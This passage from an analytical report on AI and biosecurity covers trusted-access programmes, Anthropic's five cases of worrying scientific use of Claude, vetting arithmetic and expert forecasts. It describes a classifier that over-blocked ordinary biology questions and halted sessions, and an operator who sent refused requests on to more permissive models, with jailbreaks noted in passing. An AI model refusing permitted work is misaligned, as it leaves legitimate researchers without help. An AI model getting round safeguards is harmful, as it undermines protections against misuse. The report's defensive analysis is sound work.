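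### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British plan comes closer to funding a defence from start to finish. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent nonprofit and will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The government is giving it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

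Up to £200 million of the £300 million total is support in kind rather than cash. OpenAI's £100 million covers computing power, credits for using its models and trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic's contribution, of up to £100 million, covers credits, access and technical support. Credits save money for a team that would otherwise buy them, but a lab can't use them to pay a technician or build a ventilation system. The companies also set the price of the credits. Physical work therefore depends on the government's £100 million, which is roughly what the 2026 Ebola response alone needed in emergency funding.

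The lab's public partners may matter more than its credits. They include the UK Health Security Agency, which would have to act on an early warning, and the government's animal health and defence science agencies. The lab will also work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. If a new vaccine waits months for approval, agreeing with the regulator in advance on the evidence it needs could save more time than better design software.

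Google DeepMind has agreed to collaborate on research and "will look to provide" trusted access to its models, a weaker promise than the other two companies made. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will share its models and expertise. In October the Cabinet Office had not yet given details of the lab's scientific advisory committee, so the lab was still being set up and had no defence to test.

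Much depends on organisations like these because biodefence is more than a technology problem, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own plan. The company asks governments to pay for testing facilities, support manufacturing and turn successful pilots into lasting capacity. An AI company can give a new user access to a model in a day, but the work left to governments takes years and provides most of the protection.

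### Five cases in which scientists raised concern

All of these programmes assume that vetting can separate defenders from people who might cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on that assumption. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for biology that worried the company, including two that concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous. The cases show what vetting would have to detect, but not how often vetted users turn out to be a risk, because Anthropic doesn't describe any of the users as members of its verification programme.

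The five cases involved people with links to institutions or state-supported research, rather than amateurs with an obvious plan. One request described civilian researchers but placed their work at a military institute. Another user had what Anthropic called a credible institutional context and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The third case involved a state-associated laboratory, and the last two involved state-supported research with largely medical aims.

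Many of these people might have passed a check of their qualifications, employer and funding. In two cases, users wanted help with grant applications, and grant documents are among the things NTI suggests checking before releasing the riskiest tools. A grant shows that a funder approved a project, but not what the funder wants the results for.

Even an honest scientist may not know whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Interviewing them about their motives would not have revealed the programme's purpose. An outsider would have needed information about the institution, which a government intelligence agency is more likely to have than an AI company.

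The users' behaviour gave Anthropic more evidence. They hid their location or identity because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their countries. But an ordinary cancer researcher in the same country would have the same reason to hide, so concealment is better evidence of breaking the company's rules than of planning harm. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

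Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, a headline that goes further than the evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* noted that the company named no researchers or institutions. Withholding the names protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether Anthropic judged the cases correctly.

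The amount of help Claude gave varied. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher on the company's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. In another, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers didn't stop it, partly because the stated goal was to make a pathogen less harmful. The two medical projects also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts working on something new.

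Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It runs such a programme, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The cases also show a weakness in this approach, because the company would have learned little from credentials alone. Trusted access may be more useful after a user has joined, because the developer then knows which institution is responsible, can compare requests with the approved project, and has someone to call when they don't match.

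Bans may also work better in such a programme. In May, Anthropic banned an operator's accounts, and the operator returned within days under new identities. Someone expelled from a trusted programme would have to find another institution willing to vouch for them, which is much harder than opening an account.

### Wrong rejections, wrong admissions and leaks

Vetting rejects some legitimate applicants and admits some dangerous ones. Because dangerous applicants are rare, most of the people rejected will be harmless. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply and ten of them would misuse the model. If the checks reject nine of those ten and 10% of everyone else, the programme turns away 1,008 people, of whom 999 are legitimate. It admits 8,991 legitimate users and one dangerous one.

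Let b be the expected harm that each legitimate user prevents, and m the expected harm that the dangerous user adds. The programme reduces harm overall if

8,991 × b > m.

This doesn't show that the checks are strict enough. Stricter checks might catch all ten dangerous applicants but reject half of the legitimate ones, leaving 4,995 users and a benefit of 4,995 × b. The looser checks are better only if the extra 3,996 defenders prevent more harm than the one dangerous user adds, so m must be less than 3,996 × b. If m is 6,000 × b, for example, the looser programme still has a net benefit, but a smaller one than the stricter programme.

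Nobody knows b or m. Most users may prevent very little harm, since many will be working on cancer or crops, while a few who build a good screening tool may prevent a great deal. That is a reason to choose users by what they intend to build, as Rosalind Biodefense does, rather than admit every qualified biologist. The value of m could be very large if one insider could cause a pandemic, or small if the insider could have got similar help from a freely downloadable model.

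The risk of a leak also grows with the number of users. If each institution independently has a 0.5% chance of a serious leak per year, the chance of at least one leak per year is about 10% for a programme with 20 institutions and about 63% for one with 200. A single account can also hide many users. In one of Anthropic's five cases, the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Hosted access limits the damage from a leak, because the developer can close the account as soon as it notices. This stops further help, though the user keeps what they have already learned. If someone steals a full model, the developer can never cut off their access, which is the main reason for NTI's stricter checks on downloads.

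The companies make most of these choices themselves. OpenAI can suspend a customer "in its sole discretion", and each company decides how much risk to accept to serve more users. Anthropic's work with the US government brings in an outside authority, but that authority serves American interests. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported growing calls for the government to review new models instead of relying on voluntary consultation. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know such reviews are taking place. Reviewing models would not settle who decides which scientists may use them.

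### Defensive work that creates dangerous knowledge

Even a loyal defender can produce something an attacker wants. NTI gives the example of tools that help vaccine developers by predicting how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Someone could use the same predictions to design a more dangerous variant. In the DNA screening study, Wittmann and colleagues had to generate designs that the software missed before anyone could fix it, and then had to restrict access to those designs.

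OpenAI bars partners from using its models to plan or carry out dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined by the US government. These are experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. The rule excludes the most clearly hazardous work, but much useful research is close to what it prohibits. Anthropic accepts that the work in one of its five cases could help people recognise a natural pandemic threat early. It also thinks the findings could help someone create such a threat deliberately, and the research itself could cause a laboratory accident.

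The break-even rule shows how a defensive project can increase expected harm. Suppose a project enables defenders to stop 20% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, but its published findings make each attempt 1.3 times as likely to succeed. Expected harm is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times what it would have been without the project. If the team shares the findings only with defenders who can use them, and nothing leaks, expected harm falls by 20%.

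A programme needs rules about results as well as users, because vetting a scientist doesn't control who can read the paper they later publish. The tiers that IBBIS runs for the DNA screening data are one model for such rules.

### What it costs to refuse defenders

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it largely blocked almost everyone from using the model for advanced biology. Its tests had shown that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and significantly help a malicious user. Anthropic also cited a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Without such broad blocks, the company would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

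That choice caused problems for users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

Anthropic loosened the classifier in August because so many of the questions it blocked were harmless. Staff rewrote the rules for what it should block, with advice from internal and external experts, and then retrained it. The new version narrows the wide safety margin they had originally left around dangerous subjects. The company checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. It published the size of the reduction in blocks, but no matching figure for dangerous requests that now get through.

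The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, the work most biodefence teams do. In describing its Life Science Research Special Access Program, OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Refusing defenders' requests delays their work and doesn't necessarily stop attackers. In one of the five cases, the operator of a service for scientists sent requests that Claude had refused to more permissive models. A vaccine developer who follows the rules is less likely to do that. Strict safeguards can therefore hinder honest users more than dishonest ones, unless the honest users have another way to get access.

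Trusted access is supposed to give researchers help that the model otherwise refuses, so the harm from refusals depends on how quickly access reaches the people who need it. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's blocks in early August. About a month later, it had enrolled only its first life scientists, all of them in the United States. At that point, a vaccine researcher in Kinshasa could get Fable 5's help with explaining a patient's blood test, but not with designing a vaccine.

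## What forecasters and expert reviews conclude

No access programme has published an estimate of how much it lowers the risk of a biological attack. A panel of forecasters has estimated a similar effect for a different set of precautions.

### A forecast that comes close to an offset

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

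The institute asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and AI companies took certain precautions. The experts' median answers included these:

| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
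| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but leading models are closed and protected against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers must screen orders and customers | 0.4% |

The last two rows amount to an estimate of offset. The AI ability multiplies the yearly risk by about four, so a full offset would require cutting the new figure by 76%. The precautions would cut it by 68%, removing almost nine tenths of the added risk but leaving the yearly risk slightly above its original level.

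Some of that reduction may have little to do with AI. Compulsory DNA screening would also stop attackers who never used a chatbot, which lowers total risk without reducing the help AI gives other attackers. The forecast also counts all epidemics above a threshold equally, whatever their size. If AI made the worst epidemics larger, expected harm could rise even if the number of epidemics stayed the same.

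These figures are rough. The experts gave a slightly higher risk for an AI that scores well on a virology test than for one that lets half of untrained people make a live virus, which seems a far more dangerous ability. The difference may be noise, but either way it is a reason not to rely on the second digit of any of these figures.

Early access for defenders is separate from both precautions, though it could contribute to them. Outside testers find jailbreaks for developers to fix, and a screening company could use a new model to improve its software. But the panel assumed that the precautions were already in force, and early access can't make a government pass a law or a company keep its weights private. Neither precaution is in force yet, since the American screening rules cover only federally funded researchers and developers still publish capable open-weight models.

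### What happened to the forecast

Most of the panel expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, have also scored far above the expert baseline.

Taken literally, this would mean that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. But the offset estimate depends on the ability in the third row of the table, and there is no such result for that ability. The closest public evidence is the Active Site laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit from AI.

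A second survey by the same institute suggests that forecasters did not take the first result literally either. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results came out. AI had already passed the virology test, yet the median forecast of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The participants were different and the question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but a fivefold rise in risk should still have been visible. Either the new panel did not know about the test result, or it thought the test mattered less than the first panel had.

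The second panel also predicted the trial itself, and mostly got it wrong:

| Novices who complete the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they were closer than superforecasters on uplift, the relative effect of AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while superforecasters expected AI to double it.

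Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. If the first panel reached its 1.5% estimate by assuming that an AI that could pass the test would also help novices in the laboratory, the estimate was probably too high for the models of 2025.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the yearly risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the new evidence and to the forecasters having seen one another's answers. Seeing others' answers can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

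The panel also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That result would raise the panel's median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The panel therefore expects a fivefold gain in laboratory success to slightly more than double the risk, presumably because attackers face other obstacles too. Defenders would have to cut the risk by about 57% to return it to 0.3%, compared with 80% if the risk also rose fivefold.

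Righetti estimates a similar rise, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. This estimate is not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run a survey for it.

### Lone attackers and states

Reviews of the subject rarely give probabilities. Four from 2026 all favour layered defence, which combines several measures so that each can catch some of what the others miss. They are the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a RAND report, the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, and the summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

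RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026) argues for layered defenses on the grounds that different attackers have different weaknesses. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the RAND team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources to a state nearly level with the United States in AI and biology. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which has to be deterred. Some groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

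RAND proposes nine measures with four aims, which Axios lists as controlling access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, spotting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. One of the measures is to pool warning signs, because an AI company might see a strange question and a DNA supplier might see a strange order, but neither would be very suspicious without knowing what the other saw.

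Expected harm can be written as H = N × p × D, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage. Deterrence lowers N, and blocking an attacker lowers p. RAND concentrates on N and p and says less about D because it examines how to prevent a release rather than cope with one.

Participants in the Livermore workshop drew a similar distinction when discussing attackers. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises their two days of discussion in March, which brought together policy, military, academic and industry specialists. They defined a threat as capability combined with intent. They were nearly sure that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran could make biological weapons, but much less sure that any of them intends to use them, with North Korea a partial exception. Some doubted even this much, because there is little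 public information to confirm what the US government says.

Participants saw the opposite problem for terrorists. Groups with political aims want an attack that everyone can see and trace to them, and a disease outbreak serves both aims poorly. Apocalyptic groups might want to use a pathogen, but they are few, small and short of resources. Participants expected AI to help with parts of the work but not to replace all the skills that a usable weapon requires.

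Guerra (2026), who led the RAND report, is more worried about the future in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Guerra notes that nearly all modern bioterrorism has used substances such as anthrax and ricin, which don't pass from person to person. In August, scientists reported in *Science* that AI models had designed new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra says that this work took elite scientists and excellent laboratories, and that AI cannot yet design viruses that infect people. If it could, a small attack might grow into a large one.

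This division matters because different forms of early access work against different attackers. Pre-release testing strengthens the safeguards on a public model, which mainly hinders people who depend on that model. A state can train its own model or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. Against a state, defenders would do better to use AI to detect an outbreak, identify who caused it and respond quickly. The Livermore participants thought AI especially promising for finding traces of engineering that might reveal where a pathogen came from. Because this work has no natural end date, trusted access could support it better than two months of pre-release access.

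Deterrence also depends on what a potential attacker believes. Guerra argues that a fast response deters attacks only if governments have publicly shown that they can mount one, and gives CEPI's funding of a vaccine for the 2026 Ebola outbreak as an example. By the end of November there was still no approved vaccine, which might lead a hostile government to conclude that a biological attack would be effective.

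### Where the reviews place testing and early access

The Belfer Center's proposal is the strictest on pre-release testing. It would require biosecurity evaluations for advanced models, monitoring after release and incident reporting, with a federal body such as CAISI setting the standards. Companies that submitted to independent audits and thorough red teaming could get tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. These measures are only part of prevention, the first of six stages, which is followed by detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term resilience. The Center accepts that prevention alone will not remove the risk.

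A new model cannot supply much of what they propose. They want a national system to monitor wastewater and genetic data for unfamiliar pathogens, and a trust fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. An AI company could help analyse the data, but people would still have to collect the samples every week for years.

The Livermore participants also wanted government-led evaluations of leading models and thought companies' own safeguards were insufficient. They raised a problem for defenders that AI companies' announcements hardly mention, which is that government secrecy rules keep data from the companies and scientists who would need it to improve a defence by trial and error. Even with access to an excellent model, a vetted laboratory may therefore lack suitable data to use with it.

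Buchanan and colleagues report that most of the technology for a strong defence already exists, but that nobody has assembled it into a working system. The clearest example is surveillance, where officials often don't know what to do with the data that existing programmes collect, or who is supposed to act on it. Participants blamed a cycle in which funding rises after each crisis and falls once the danger has passed. If they are right, money and unclear responsibility hold American biodefence back more than a shortage of capable AI does, and early access would not fix either of those problems.

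RAND's plan provides access for defenders mainly by exempting legitimate scientists from its proposed limits on biological data. Guerra warns that such limits and DNA screening would only hinder attackers, not stop them, because some don't need AI or a commercial DNA supplier, and people can jailbreak even well-guarded models. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years to build and that several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. By comparison, the head start in Project Glasswing is about two months.

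The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts wrote, makes no policy recommendations. It treats pre-release tests as useful but warns that they do not reliably predict how a model will behave or how people will use it in the real world. It cites only one study for the view that biology favours attackers.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) ranks precautions by likely impact and feasibility, and proposes a similar mix. Its priorities include AI agents for biosecurity, better surveillance, and rewards for people who report safety faults. A reward program resembles outside testing, except that anyone could take part and it could continue after release.

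Experts disagree most sharply about whether the overall effect favors defenders or attackers. Participants in the Livermore session on terrorism generally felt that new technology is a net benefit to American security, mainly because it speeds up the development of vaccines and drugs. In another session of the same workshop, participants thought AI was increasing the attacker's advantage, though many added that defensive AI may be the only way to keep up. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense sides with the second group and writes that language models can now give meaningful guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. The Active Site trial doesn't contradict this, but it shows how much can go wrong between a novice getting meaningful guidance and completing the work.

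### Shared evidence and shared people

The agreement between the four reviews would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently. Their methods do differ. The international report surveys published research. RAND sorted attackers and matched defences to them. The Belfer Center consulted scholars, officials and company founders at length. The Livermore summary records what participants said at a meeting, without naming them or testing their claims.

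But the field is small and its reports share contributors, so one mistaken assumption could appear in several of them and look like a consensus. Shankar Sundaram of Livermore, which is one of OpenAI's partners, is a contributing author of the Belfer report, and Jason Matheny of RAND advised on it. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists that RAND held in January 2026 to design precautions. It shares one author with RAND's August report and another with RAND's earlier study of why biology favours attackers. Such overlap is expected among leading specialists and is not improper.

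The experiments overlap as well. The Microsoft study of DNA screening supports RAND's argument that no single safeguard is enough. SecureBio helped create the virology test, and its work with the Forecasting Research Institute showed that AI had passed it. SecureBio then used the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra. A flaw in the test's questions would affect a forecast, the check on that forecast and a release decision.

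*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on the subject was at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. There are better trials now, but only a handful, and reviewers can read the same result in opposite ways. Optimists at Livermore cited AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria as a sign of what biotechnology could achieve, while Guerra sees them as a warning.

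### What a record without attacks can settle

No attacker is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help. Anthropic's disclosure of five worrying cases intensified the debate about slowing AI down (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*), but none of them was an attack. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that worst-case scenarios wrongly dominate policy on unconventional weapons.

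Years without such an epidemic are weak evidence for either side. If the true yearly risk were 0.3%, the chance of going 25 years without one would be about 93%. If the risk were 1.5%, the chance would still be about 69%. It would take around 190 years without one to favour the lower figure by ten to one, and the technology will change before then.

Why biological attacks have been so rare matters more than how long they have been rare. Buchanan and colleagues write that their near-total absence "has no good explanation", and suggest that technical barriers seem low. Yet the workshop's own session on terrorism concluded that a usable weapon would remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups. If difficulty has been holding attackers back, AI could remove some of it, and the past would be a poor guide. AI would change much less if hardly anyone wants to carry out such an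 attack. Experts hold both views, and their forecasts probably depend on which they find more convincing.

Forecasters also disagree about the size of the risk. In the second survey, the median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about estimating such risks, concludes that checking forecasts against real outcomes remains an unsolved problem, and that even the human baseline is uncertain because groups of experts disagree. Some participants proposed having language models simulate experts. This would produce more estimates at lower cost, but there would be no more attacks to check them against.

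RAND also uses a different scale, considering only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 caused about seven million reported deaths, so if RAND's scale refers to deaths, its events begin at around 70 million, or 700 times the threshold in the first forecast. A precaution that works well against the smaller kind of event could fail against the larger, and the 0.3% figure does not estimate how often the larger kind would happen.

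Experts' forecasts about the intermediate steps can still be tested. In a repeat of the Active Site trial, the forecasters expect 7% of novices with AI to complete the central tasks with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They also said in advance that if half of novices succeeded, their median estimate of the yearly risk would be 1.3%.
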